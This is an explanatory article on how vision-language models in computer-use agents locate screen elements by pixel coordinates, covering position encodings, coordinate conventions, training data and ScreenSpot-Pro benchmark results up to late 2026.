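# Locating screen elements by pixel coordinates: how accurate vision-language models are and how they fail

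## What does it mean to locate a screen element from pixels alone?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by looking at the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It relies on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. A program sends the model the user's task and a screenshot, the model replies with an action, and the program performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. This loop repeats until the model replies with ordinary text instead of an action. Many of the actions are clicks, which each need a target on the screen.

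Suppose a model is told to "click Submit" on a web form. The screenshot is 1280 pixels wide and 800 high, and the Submit button spans 560 to 680 pixels from the left and 610 to 650 pixels from the top. The model can write a pixel position, such as (620, 630), and the program moves the mouse there and clicks. If other software has already drawn a different number on everything that looks clickable, the model can write the button's number, such as 7. If the program also supplies a text list of the page's controls, the model can write the identifier listed for the button named "Submit", such as e14. The browser then clicks the element itself, and the model doesn't need the button's location on the screen.

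In direct coordinate prediction, the model receives only the screenshot and the instruction, and outputs a point or a box as numbers. In set-of-mark prompting, it answers with the number of a mark drawn on the screenshot. A model can also answer with an element's identifier, which comes from one of two structures that software maintains in addition to the image. One is the DOM (Document Object Model), the tree of elements from which a browser builds a web page. In this tree, a form contains text fields and a button, and the button contains its label. The other is the accessibility tree, a list of controls and labels that browsers and operating systems expose to assistive tools such as screen readers, which read an interface aloud for blind users.

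| Method | What the model receives | Its answer to "click Submit" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct coordinate prediction | Screenshot and instruction | (620, 630) |
| Set-of-mark prompting | Screenshot with numbers drawn on it, and instruction | 7 |
| Selection from the DOM or accessibility tree | Text list of elements, sometimes a screenshot too, and instruction | e14 |

Developers use the methods at both ends of this table today. *Snapshots*, part of the documentation for the browser-automation library Playwright, shows an accessibility tree printed as text. A to-do list becomes a few short lines, one of them `checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`, and to tick that box the model sends back `e10`. In *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who want its Claude models to operate a desktop, a click is the command `left_click` with a coordinate such as [512, 742], meaning 512 pixels from the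 left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. The coordinate applies only to that image, so if the program shrank the screenshot before sending it, the program has to scale the coordinate back up.

### Grounding, points and boxes

Grounding means finding the place in an image that a phrase or instruction refers to. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, set it up for screens as a prediction problem: given a screenshot and a description of one element on it, the model estimates

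p(location | screenshot, description).

The location is either a point or a bounding box. A point is a pair of numbers, the distance across and the distance down. A bounding box is a rectangle around the element, given by its left, top, right and bottom edges. For example, the Submit button's box is (560, 610, 680, 650).

A point (x, y) hits a box (l, t, r, b) when l ≤ x ≤ r and t ≤ y ≤ b. The share of predictions that hit is the point-in-box accuracy, which Cheng and colleagues call click accuracy. When a model outputs a box instead of a point, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a test on full-screen images of professional software, uses the centre of that box as the prediction. Point-in-box scoring matches how buttons behave. A click at (565, 648), in the bottom left corner of Submit, works as well as one in the middle, while a click at (620, 655) misses by five pixels and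 does nothing or triggers something else. The same five-pixel error can therefore still land on a large button but miss a small one.

The model has to identify which element an instruction refers to and then give its location, and it can fail at either part separately. The first part is trivial for "Click Submit", since the word is on the button. It is harder for one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a phone screenshot with the instruction "View the new album of Jony J", because the model has to infer what to tap from a goal. Icons are harder still, because the model has to recognize what a small drawing stands for. More than a third of the targets in the ScreenSpot-Pro test have no text.

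Some authors use "grounding" more broadly. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) use it for the whole process of turning a plan in words into an action the browser can execute, so choosing an element from a list also counts.

### From element lists to coordinates

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of acting by position back to a 2017 system by Shi and colleagues, which chose a position on a coarse grid. The field then moved away from this approach for some years because language models could read only text. Of the 87 agents in the survey, 35 worked from text alone, and naming an element directly was the most common way to act.

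MindAct, a web agent from 2023, worked this way and did not use the page's appearance. Pages in its test set had around 600 elements on average, and the HTML of one page was roughly 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), far too long to give the model whole. A small ranking model therefore picked the 50 most likely elements. The language model then saw these a few at a time as a multiple-choice question, with "none of these" as an option. The elements it chose went into further rounds until one remained.

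In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It could look at a page and describe the right action, but it could not reliably give the coordinates for it. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2023) reported that the model "can hardly produce a sequence of accurate coordinates for a dog". To avoid coordinates, the paper used a separate program to divide the image into regions and draw a number on each. GPT-4V, which reads numbers well, then chose a region by its number.

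Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of this weakness three months later, using tasks such as renting a truck at the lowest rate on live websites. GPT-4V wrote its next step as a sentence, such as "Move the cursor over the 'Find Your Truck' button and perform a click", and a human carried it out. With that help the model completed 51.1% of the tasks, against 13.3% for GPT-4 working from text alone. Because a human placed the clicks, 51.1% measures how well GPT-4V could plan and is an upper limit on what it could have done unaided. In tests on saved pages, the best automatic method for turning the sentences into clicks, which again used a multiple-choice list of HTML elements, fell 20 to 30% short of the human one. Drawn marks did worse on crowded web pages, where GPT-4V often described the correct element and then gave the number of a different one.

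Two groups then trained models to write coordinates directly. Cheng and colleagues published SeeClick in January 2024. They started from Qwen-VL, an open vision-language model with 9.6 billion parameters, and trained it on about a million examples. Many came from some 300,000 web pages whose HTML gave the text and position of each element without hand labeling. The question took the form "where should I click if I want to…" and the right answer was text such as "click (0.49, 0.40)", meaning 49% of the way across the image and 40% of the way down. On ScreenSpot, a benchmark the group built from phone, desktop and web screenshots, Qwen-VL hit 5.2% of the targets before this training and 53.4% after it. GPT-4V hit 16.2%. Since SeeClick and Qwen-VL are the same network at the same size, the gain must have come from the training examples. The method uses the page's HTML only during training.

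Anthropic brought this skill to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and announced it in *Introducing computer use* on 22 October 2024, when developers got access to a public beta. The model looked at screenshots and counted how many pixels across and down to move the cursor. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* says that "training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical". The training used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and the company was surprised by how fast the skill carried over to other software. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports results on OSWorld, a set of real tasks on a desktop computer. OSWorld can supply the accessibility tree as text, but Anthropic gave the model only screenshots. Claude finished 14.9% of the tasks within the standard 15 steps and 22% when allowed 50. The next-best system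 working from screenshots scored 7.8%, and people score about 72%. These scores are for whole tasks, so a failure could come from bad planning rather than a misplaced click.

Scores for clicking alone came to matter as benchmarks got harder. When Li and colleagues released ScreenSpot-Pro in January 2025, the best model they tested hit 18.9% of the targets. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026 (Fortune, 2026), listed 92.7% on the same benchmark, beside the model's results in coding and mathematics. OpenAI labels the result "no tools", meaning the model could not crop the image, zoom in or run code on it, and reports the best score at any effort setting. The two figures do not measure progress in one kind of model, because Li and colleagues tested small open models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while GPT-6 Astra is among the strongest commercial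 systems. The launch page does show that a leading laboratory now treats placing a click as a basic skill worth reporting.

### Why do without the tree?

The main reason to locate controls by pixels is that a great deal of software has no usable list of controls, which would let a model name a button exactly. Some web applications, including drawing tools and maps, paint their whole interface onto a canvas, which appears in the browser's tree as one blank element. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* recommends clicking by coordinates in those cases, and also for custom controls that have no accessibility data. A remote desktop window receives pictures of another machine's screen, so the local computer can identify the window but not the controls inside it. Most games also draw their own menus frame by frame.

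Ordinary desktop programs fall somewhere between. Sager and colleagues describe HTML and Android's equivalent as fairly consistent, because most developers build on the same standard frameworks. The tree that Windows exposes is often less complete, because programs use many different toolkits, some of them very old. Cheng and colleagues make the same complaint about iOS and desktop applications, whose structure is difficult to access. They add that web pages, Android phones and Windows programs each use a different format, so an agent that depends on structure needs separate handling for each, while a pair of coordinates works on all of them. Anthropic gave much the same reason in 2024, when it wrote that developers had until then built special tools to suit the model and that "we can make the model fit the tools".

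Even where a tree exists, it can differ from the screen. The DOM may hold a button that a cookie notice covers or the page's styling hides. Zheng and colleagues found that many elements contain no text of their own, because their visible labels belong to neighbouring elements. Identifiers also go out of date. Playwright's are valid only until the page changes, after which a click on e10 fails and the agent has to fetch a new list. A screenshot can go out of date too, but it shows only what was visible when it was taken.

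Another argument, that trees are too long, has held up less well. Zheng and colleagues found that the 423 HTML elements behind one screenshot would take 186,490 text tokens, while GPT-4V used 1,445 for the image. The comparison is fair for raw HTML but misleading for a trimmed accessibility tree, which takes less processing than a screenshot, according to Playwright.

Sager and colleagues make the most ambitious claim for pixels. They argue that agents trained on structured text learn shortcuts that break on unfamiliar sites, whereas the look of interfaces follows shared conventions. They cite Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, where text-based agents succeeded less than 10% of the time and image-based agents up to 38%. However, the 38% comes from Zheng and colleagues' work with GPT-4V, where the best automatic agent used the screenshot to decide what to do and then chose the element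 from a list of HTML elements. The comparison is therefore good evidence for showing the model a screenshot, but not for asking it where to click.

For ordinary web pages, toolmakers still tend to favour the accessibility tree. Playwright uses identifiers by default, and its makers consider them more reliable than coordinates for most web applications. Developers can turn on its *Vision Mode*, which adds clicking by position, to reach elements that the accessibility tree does not expose. Anthropic's computer use tool works entirely in screenshot pixels, but for tasks that stay inside web pages, Anthropic points developers to a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself.

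## How does a model turn a screenshot into coordinates?

A typical vision-language model writes coordinates as numerals, one token at a time, as it would write a sentence. It first converts the screenshot into a list of vectors and puts them in one sequence with the words of the instruction. No part of it measures distances on the screen. This section follows each step using the 1280 by 800 screenshot with the Submit button. The button's box is (560, 610, 680, 650) and its centre is (620, 630). Most of the details come from Qwen-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, because its developers have published the design of each part.

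### From pixels to visual tokens

The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the model's three parts: a vision encoder, a small merging network and a language model. Software first resizes the screenshot so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels. For this image the nearest such size is 1288 by 812. The encoder then cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, 92 across and 58 down, and turns each of the 5,336 patches into a vector.

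The patches then pass through the encoder's 32 layers, which use attention to update each patch's vector with a weighted mix of the others. To save computation, in 28 of the layers each patch attends only to patches in its own 8-by-8 window, while the other four layers connect the whole screen. The merging network then combines each block of 2 by 2 patches into one visual token, a vector of the same length as the ones the language model uses for words. The screenshot is now a grid of 46 columns and 29 rows, or 1,334 visual tokens, and the Submit button touches ten of them.

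Commercial models use units of similar size. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives one visual token for each 28 by 28 pixels, so Claude also uses 1,334 tokens for this screenshot. Claude pads the right and bottom edges of an image this size with blank pixels instead of stretching it, but it shrinks larger images. Google's *Image understanding* gives 258 tokens for each 768 by 768 pixel tile in its Gemini models, or roughly one token for every 48 by 48 pixels. In all of these models, a token covers far more than the one pixel a click targets.

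### How position gets into the model

With attention alone, the language model would compute the same thing if the 1,334 tokens were shuffled. It therefore needs a position encoding to indicate where in the image each patch lies. Most current models use a version of rotary position embedding (RoPE).

Attention compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another, and the dot product of the two decides how much the first token takes from the second. RoPE treats each vector as a list of pairs of numbers, draws each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For position m and pair j the angle is

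m × θⱼ, with θⱼ = b^(−2j/d),

where d is the length of the vector and b is a fixed base. After both vectors have turned, their dot product depends on the difference between the two positions, so the model can respond to how far apart two tokens are. Qwen2.5-VL compares vectors of 128 numbers. With a base of 10,000, a common choice, the first pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per position and the last by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. Fast pairs separate neighbours, and slow pairs separate tokens that are far apart.

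Text needs only one position number per token, but an image has rows and columns. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, therefore introduced multimodal RoPE, or MRoPE, which gives each token three numbers: time t, height h and width w. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) writes it compactly. The vector x splits into three chunks, and each chunk turns according to its own number:

MRoPE(x, (t, h, w)) = concat(Rₜ x⁽ᵗ⁾, Rₕ x⁽ʰ⁾, R_w x⁽ʷ⁾).

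For words, all three numbers are equal and the scheme reduces to ordinary RoPE. Within a single image, t stays constant, h is the row and w is the column. If ten text tokens, numbered 0 to 9, come before the screenshot, its numbering starts at 10. The token at the left end of the Submit button, in row 22 and column 20 counting from zero, then gets (10, 32, 30). The first word after the image gets 56, one more than the largest number used so far.

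According to *GIRAFFE* (2024), time, height and width split the vector unequally, in the ratio 2:3:3, or 16, 24 and 24 of the 64 pairs. The original scheme assigns the pairs in order, so time gets the fastest-turning ones and width the slowest. With the same base of 10,000, moving down one row turns the fastest height pair by about 6 degrees, while moving across one column turns the fastest width pair by only 0.2 degrees. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) that this imbalance makes models worse at locating screen elements, and they assigned the pairs in turn so that each direction gets both fast and slow ones. The Qwen team independently arrived at nearly the same design to handle long videos, and adopted it in Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

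Position also enters earlier, in the vision encoder. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes two common designs. Qwen2.5-VL uses a two-dimensional RoPE in the encoder and MRoPE in the language model. InternVL3, another open model, adds a learned vector to each patch based on its place in the grid. Its language model then numbers the visual tokens in a single sequence, like words.

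The encoder may do more of the work of locating objects than the language model does. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained two small Qwen3-VL models to draw a box around the object a phrase describes, with and without the row and column numbers in the language model. It scored the boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together. Without the row and column numbers, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.9 fell by 0.7% in the model with 2 billion parameters and by 4.1% in the one with 4 billion. These losses are modest given that the numbers were the language model's only explicit record of rows and columns, probably because the tokens already carried some position from the encoder. The images were everyday photographs, though, and screenshots have much smaller targets.

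### From the instruction to the digits

The language model receives the visual tokens and the words "click Submit" as one sequence. When a prompt has a single image, Google recommends placing the text after it. A token in these models takes information only from what comes before it, so this order lets the words draw on the image through attention. Layer by layer, the vectors for "Submit" pick up information from patches that contain matching text or shapes, and the position where the answer will begin draws on both the words and the patches.

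*Self-Improving Small Object Grounding in LVLMs* (2026) mapped this attention while Qwen2.5-VL wrote the four numbers of a bounding box. The attention spread over the whole image in the early layers and settled on the target in the middle and late layers. This suggests that the network finds the object first and works out the numerals afterwards. However, the maps show only where the network draws information from, and reveal little about how it computes a number from that information.

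The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model writes one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. For an answer that begins "624", the probability is a product:

p("624…") = p("6") × p("2" after "6") × p("4" after "62") × …

with every factor also conditional on the image and the instruction. The digits matter unequally. An error in the first digit of "624" moves the click by at least 100 pixels, while an error in the last moves it by at most 5.

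### One button in several notations

The correct digits depend on the coordinate convention the developers chose in training. The table gives the Submit button's coordinates in the main conventions, rounded where necessary.

| Convention | Example | Centre of the button | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the resized image | Qwen2.5-VL | (624, 639) | (564, 619, 684, 660) |
| Pixels, no resizing needed here | Claude | (620, 630) | (560, 610, 680, 650) |
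| 0 to 1000, x first | Qwen3-VL | (484, 788) | (438, 763, 531, 813) |
| 0 to 1000, y first in boxes | Gemini | 484 across, 788 down | [763, 438, 813, 531] |
| Fractions from 0 to 1 | POINTS-GUI-G | (0.484, 0.788) | (0.438, 0.763, 0.531, 0.813) |
| Special location tokens, 1,000 steps | | one token for 484, one for 788 | four tokens |

Absolute coordinates are pixel positions in the image the model processes. Qwen2.5-VL's coordinates differ slightly from the screen's because the software stretched the screenshot by eight pixels in one dimension and twelve in the other. Claude's coordinates need no conversion at this size because padding on the right and bottom leaves the origin in place. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* explains that the developer declares a display size in Claude's computer-use tool, and the model returns click coordinates relative to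 that size.

Normalised coordinates use a fixed scale whatever the image size. Google's documentation once described Gemini's as positions on a 1000 by 1000 version of the picture, and Willison (2024) tested that description on a photograph in *Building a tool showing how Gemini Pro can return bounding boxes*. Gemini's bounding boxes list the vertical coordinate first, as in the sample answer [6, 246, 386, 526] from Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection*. When Gemini operates a computer, Google says, the developer's code has to scale its coordinates to the window. A program that took (484, 788) for pixels would click 136 pixels too far left and 158 too low, and miss the button.

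The coordinate scale also limits precision. One unit on a 0 to 1000 scale is 1.28 pixels across and 0.8 pixels down on this screen, which is fine enough for almost any button. SeeClick, a 2024 model, wrote coordinates as fractions with two decimals, so its smallest horizontal step was 12.8 pixels.

Developers can add special location tokens to the vocabulary, one for each step on the scale, so that the model writes a horizontal position as a single token instead of three digits. Other special tokens only mark where a box begins and ends. Qwen2-VL used such markers but wrote the coordinates between them in ordinary digits, such as (176,106),(232,160) for "the eyes on a giraffe".

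The same model output a single point, (348,291), to tap an icon on a phone. A point is shorter and is enough for a click, while a box also gives the element's size and can be drawn on the image for checking. Qwen3-VL's developers trained it on both.

### Why the conversion is hard

Within the network, the button's position is represented by a pattern of rotated vectors and whatever the vision encoder stored in each token, but the model has to give its answer as text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider this the main difficulty, because the model must learn from examples alone which numerals match which position codes. In Qwen2.5-VL's resized image, the centre of the button lies in column 22, which begins at pixel 616 (22 × 28), but no step of the architecture performs that multiplication. The centre is 8 pixels past the start of the column, and that offset has to come from the contents of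 the tokens, since the language model's position encoding gives one value to a whole 28-pixel square.

Pages offer other hints, such as the usual position of a Submit button below a form, but these are of limited use. *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models kept predicting the same few points when their position encodings were shuffled.

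Each convention makes a different part of the conversion difficult. With absolute pixels, column 22 always covers pixels 616 to 643, however wide the image is, but a larger screen requires numbers that the model may seldom have written in training. A 0 to 1000 scale keeps the numbers in a familiar range, but the model has to account for the image's full size, because column 22 means 484 in an image 46 columns wide and about half that in one twice as wide.

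The Qwen team has tried both relative and absolute coordinates. Qwen2-VL used a 0 to 1000 scale. Qwen2.5-VL switched to absolute pixels because, the team argued, relative coordinates lose an object's real size. Qwen3-VL returned to the 0 to 1000 scale, which the team argued handles varied resolutions and shapes better and is easier for developers to use. Each switch coincided with new data and other changes to the model, so the family's rising scores don't show which convention is better.

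Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested their diagnosis by adding a few tokens before the image to serve as a ruler. Each token contains a pixel number as text and shares the position code of the patch at that distance. With a marker on every eighth patch, the markers for Qwen2.5-VL are 0, 224, 448, 672 and so on. To write 624, the model can copy 448 and add 176, and the amount to add stays below 224 however large the screen is. Training the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with these markers raised its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the screens are larger than those in the training data, from 31.1% to 37.2%. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself, but the result fits the idea that the model is held back by converting position to coordinates, and not just by recognizing the button.

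### Making the examples

Models learn the conversion mostly by supervised training on triples: a screenshot, an instruction and the correct coordinates. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(correct token | screenshot, instruction, earlier correct tokens),

summed over the tokens of the answer. For the Submit button in a 0 to 1000 convention, this raises the probability of "4", then of "8" after "4", and so on through the second number.

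Computing the loss requires a correct answer for every example, so developers look for images whose layout is already stored in machine-readable form. Web pages are the richest source, and they also supplied much of SeeClick's training data. A browser renders the page and saves a screenshot, and a script reads each element's text and rectangle from the DOM. The text becomes the instruction ("click Submit"), and the rectangle, converted to the model's coordinate format, becomes the answer. UGround, the public dataset that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used, has about 8 million labelled elements on 775,000 screenshots, or roughly ten per screenshot.

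Pictures drawn by code also come with a record of where everything is. The Qwen team rendered geometric diagrams from code to make a million examples of pointing at corners, intersections and similar features. Photographs have no such record, so the team had Qwen2.5-VL propose objects, used both that model and a separate object detector to draw boxes around them, and discarded the doubtful ones. The team's screen data combined interface metadata, parsing tools and human annotation.

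### POINTS-GUI-G, a model trained from a weak start

Most groups that specialise a model for screens start with one that already locates things well. In *POINTS-GUI-G*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's WeChat AI deliberately started with a model that had little of this ability, their own POINTS-1.5, and replaced its language model with Qwen3-8B.

The team first combined 13 public datasets with its own examples. The public datasets gave coordinates in different formats, as pixels or fractions and in lists or tags. The team rewrote all the locating tasks as two kinds of request, one for a box and one for a centre point, with every coordinate a fraction to three decimals. The required answer to a point request is only (x, y), so the target text for the Submit button is (0.484, 0.788).

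Many of the labels were wrong. Boxes from web pages and boxes drawn by other models both contained errors, so the team compared each label with the elements that OmniParser-v2, a separate program, detected in the screenshot. For a labelled box B and detected boxes D₁ to Dₙ, the score is

S = Σ area(B ∩ Dᵢ) / area(B),

and the team kept only the examples above a threshold. A label that lies wholly on one detected button scores 1, and a label on blank background scores 0. For labels that were single points, the team drew a small square around the point before computing the score. The filter has a blind spot, because a correct label on an element that OmniParser-v2 misses also scores low and drops out.

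The team then made the examples harder. They scored each screen by how many elements it had and how widely the elements were spread, and removed sparse screens and those with oversized targets. They had a language model write web code imitating dense professional programs, such as the code editor VS Code, and rendered it at high resolution to get exact positions for small controls. They also pasted several windows over desktop backgrounds so that some elements covered others.

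Zhao and colleagues had kept the vision encoder frozen in their earlier models. Training it along with the rest of the model improved accuracy substantially. They suspect that the encoder's original training included few screenshots. They had also limited training images to 2000 by 2000 pixels but tested on larger ones. Raising the training limit and capping the size of test images together added more than ten points on ScreenSpot-Pro. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for each predicted point that fell inside the target box.

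In February 2026 the finished model, POINTS-GUI-G, with 8 billion parameters, hit 59.9% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size that could already locate objects well, scored 49.9%, and MAI-UI-8B, the best model of that size in the comparison, scored 65.8%. On ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of the easier ScreenSpot test, POINTS-GUI-G reached 95.7%, slightly ahead of both. Starting out weak at locating objects is therefore not a great obstacle, although the model had gone through large-scale general training before any of the work on screens. It is less clear how much each step contributed, because the team's chart of progress averages all the models built at each stage and so doesn't isolate the effect of cleaner data or of training the encoder.

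## How accurate are current models?

On the main test of clicking, which uses crowded professional software, the best commercial models now hit about nine targets in ten. They are less exact at drawing a box around an object. The imprecision hardly matters for a click, but it matters when a program uses the box itself, for example to crop an image or measure a part. The two skills also need different measures, and the same prediction can score well on one and badly on the other.

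### Scoring a click and scoring a box

Point-in-box accuracy is the share of predicted points that land inside the target's true box, regardless of how far misses are from the box or how close hits are to its centre.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares a predicted box P with the true box T:

IoU = area(P ∩ T) / (area(P) + area(T) − area(P ∩ T)).

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the boxes are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. Most tests accept a box if its IoU reaches a threshold, usually 0.5.

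Suppose a model draws a box of the right size but 4 pixels too far right and 4 pixels too low. If the target is a 16 × 16 pixel icon, the two boxes share 12 × 12 = 144 pixels and together cover 256 + 256 − 144 = 368, so the IoU is about 0.39. If the target is a 200 × 40 pixel button, they share 196 × 36 = 7,056 pixels out of 8,944, and the IoU is about 0.79. A click at the centre of the predicted box lands inside the target both times, because it is off by only 4 pixels in each direction and even the icon's centre is 8 pixels from its edges. Point-in-box scoring therefore counts both predictions as correct, while an IoU threshold of 0.5 accepts only the button.

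If a predicted box has an IoU above 0.5, a click at its centre always hits the target. When the centre lies outside the target, the target can cover at most half of the predicted box, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.5. However, a click can also hit the target when the IoU is below 0.5. For a square target and a predicted box of the same size, an error of about 18% of the side in both directions lowers the IoU to 0.5, while the click still hits with an error of up to 50%. On the 16-pixel icon, a box that is 3 pixels off in both directions fails the IoU test, although the click can be almost 8 pixels off and still hit.

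Some tests require the model to find every object of certain kinds in a picture, so it can also miss objects or report ones that aren't there. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. If a photograph shows 50 pills and the model draws 45 boxes, 40 of which match a pill, its precision is 89% (40/45) and its recall is 80% (40/50). Under standard scoring, each object can match only one box, so duplicate boxes lower precision.

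Average precision combines precision and recall. The scorer ranks the boxes by the model's confidence, goes down the list, and averages the precision as the recall rises. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this score over all kinds of object. For mAP@50, a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to match. mAP@75 requires 0.75, and mAP@50:95 averages the results for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

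### The tests of clicking

Five benchmarks appear often in papers on screen grounding. They all give the model a screenshot and an instruction, and they mainly measure point-in-box accuracy.

| Benchmark | Screens | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot (2024) | Phone, desktop and web, often cropped | Large targets, 2% of the image on average |
| ScreenSpot-v2 (2024) | The same kinds of screen | Corrected labels |
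| ScreenSpot-Pro (2025) | Full screens of professional desktop software | Targets of 0.07% of the image on average |
| UI-Vision (2025) | 83 desktop applications | Also tests boxes around groups of controls, and the choice of the next action |
| OSWorld-G (2025) | Desktop screenshots | Includes instructions that no element on the screen satisfies |

ScreenSpot, the test that accompanied SeeClick, has more than 1,200 instructions. Li and colleagues criticise it for using cropped screenshots, which give the model less area to search. ScreenSpot-v2, from the developers of OS-Atlas, a family of models trained for screens, corrects wrong or ambiguous labels in the original. POINTS-GUI-G, a small model, already scores 95.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, so neither test can distinguish between strong models any more.

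ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. They cover 23 applications on Windows, macOS and Linux, including Word, Photoshop, AutoCAD, the code editor VS Code and the statistics package Stata, along with ordinary tasks in the operating systems themselves. Li and colleagues recruited people with at least five years' experience of each program and asked them to work as normally as possible. When an expert pressed a shortcut key, a tool took a screenshot and laid it over the screen. The expert then drew a box around the control and wrote the instruction on the spot, so they didn't have to remember later what a click had been for.

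At least two annotators then reviewed every example. They rewrote ambiguous instructions until each matched only one element, and checked that each box covered only the part of the control that responds to a click. If a box were too large, point-in-box scoring would count some clicks as correct even though they do nothing in the real program.

The same team deliberately made the screens hard. They preferred monitors with more than 1920 by 1080 pixels and turned off display scaling, the setting that enlarges text and buttons on sharp screens. When an expert had two monitors, one image spans both. The average target covers 0.07% of the image, which on a 1920 by 1080 screen would be a square about 38 pixels wide. Text labels accompany 62.6% of the targets. Li and colleagues classify the rest as icons, a category they use only when no text hints at the control's function.

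UI-Vision has three tasks. In the first, the model locates a single element and is scored on whether its point falls inside the element's box. In the second, it draws a box around a region of related controls, such as a toolbar, and is scored by IoU. In the third, it chooses the next action in a recorded human demonstration, which could be a click, a drag or a keystroke. A region's box is useful only if its edges are accurate, so UI-Vision is the only one of the five tests that gives much weight to edge accuracy.

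OSWorld-G is smaller, with 564 examples. Some need only text matching, while others require the model to recognise an icon, understand the layout or place the cursor very precisely, for instance between two letters. A second version of the instructions describes each target plainly enough that the model needs no knowledge of the software. If a model does much better on the plain version, its main difficulty is knowing which control to use. If it doesn't, its difficulty is finding the control or pinpointing its position. Some instructions have no valid target, and the model should decline them.

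### Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro since 2025

Li and colleagues tested eleven models when they published ScreenSpot-Pro in January 2025. Two specialist models scored highest: OS-Atlas-7B hit 18.9% of the targets and UGround hit 16.5%. Only one other model passed 10%. SeeClick, which had hit 53.4% of the targets on ScreenSpot a year earlier, hit 1.1%, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model at the time, hit 0.8%. The test did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already trained to click, so another model available then might have scored above 18.9%.

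Specialist models led that first table, but large general models have since overtaken them. In the table below, the first two rows come from researchers who ran several models side by side, and the other scores come from the laboratories that built the models. In Anthropic's runs with tools, the model also has the image file, Python with its standard libraries, and an image-cropping tool.

| Published | Model | No tools | With tools | Source |
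|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | | Li and colleagues |
| February 2026 | MAI-UI-8B | 65.8% | | Zhao and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.5% | 87.6% | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 87.9% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.3% | 93.0% | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 87.3% | 90.7% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | | OpenAI |
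| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | | OpenAI |

Of the 1,581 targets, OS-Atlas-7B missed about 1,280, GPT-5.6 Sol about 365, and GPT-6 Astra about 115. GPT-6 Astra missed less than a third as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before it.

OpenAI also lists 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 in its no-tools row, but according to a footnote, the score is for Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had already published the same no-tools score for Mythos 5 in June, so OpenAI probably copied it instead of running the test itself. Fable 5 could score a little lower. Anthropic found that Fable 5 did worse on a test of biology figures because the images triggered its safety filters, although nothing in ScreenSpot-Pro's list of software looks as likely to trigger them.

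OpenAI and Anthropic tested under different conditions. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting, which slightly favours its model because the highest of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. Anthropic ran its models at maximum effort and, for Mythos 5, averaged five runs. It also shrank the screenshots to fit each model, to at most 2,576 pixels on the longer side for Mythos 5 and 1,568 for Mythos Preview. The eight-point rise from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 without tools therefore reflects both a better model and sharper images. The section on small targets below discusses the effect of sharper images.

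The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Anthropic's prompt used to give each image's dimensions including the blank pixels added as padding. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes got confused when the copy of the image on its file system had a different resolution. It changed the prompt to give the dimensions without padding and reran the earlier models. The scores for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview are therefore comparable with each other, but not strictly with those Anthropic had published for Opus 4.8 a month earlier.

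Small differences in the table mean little in any case. If the 1,581 instructions are a sample of all the instructions one might give, the margin of error for an accuracy p is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/1581).

The margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points either way for GPT-6 Astra and about 1.6 for Mythos 5 without tools. Astra's lead of 5.4 points is well outside this range, but the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with tools (87.6% against 87.9%) is well within it. Averaging over five runs doesn't reduce the margin much, since every run uses the same instructions.

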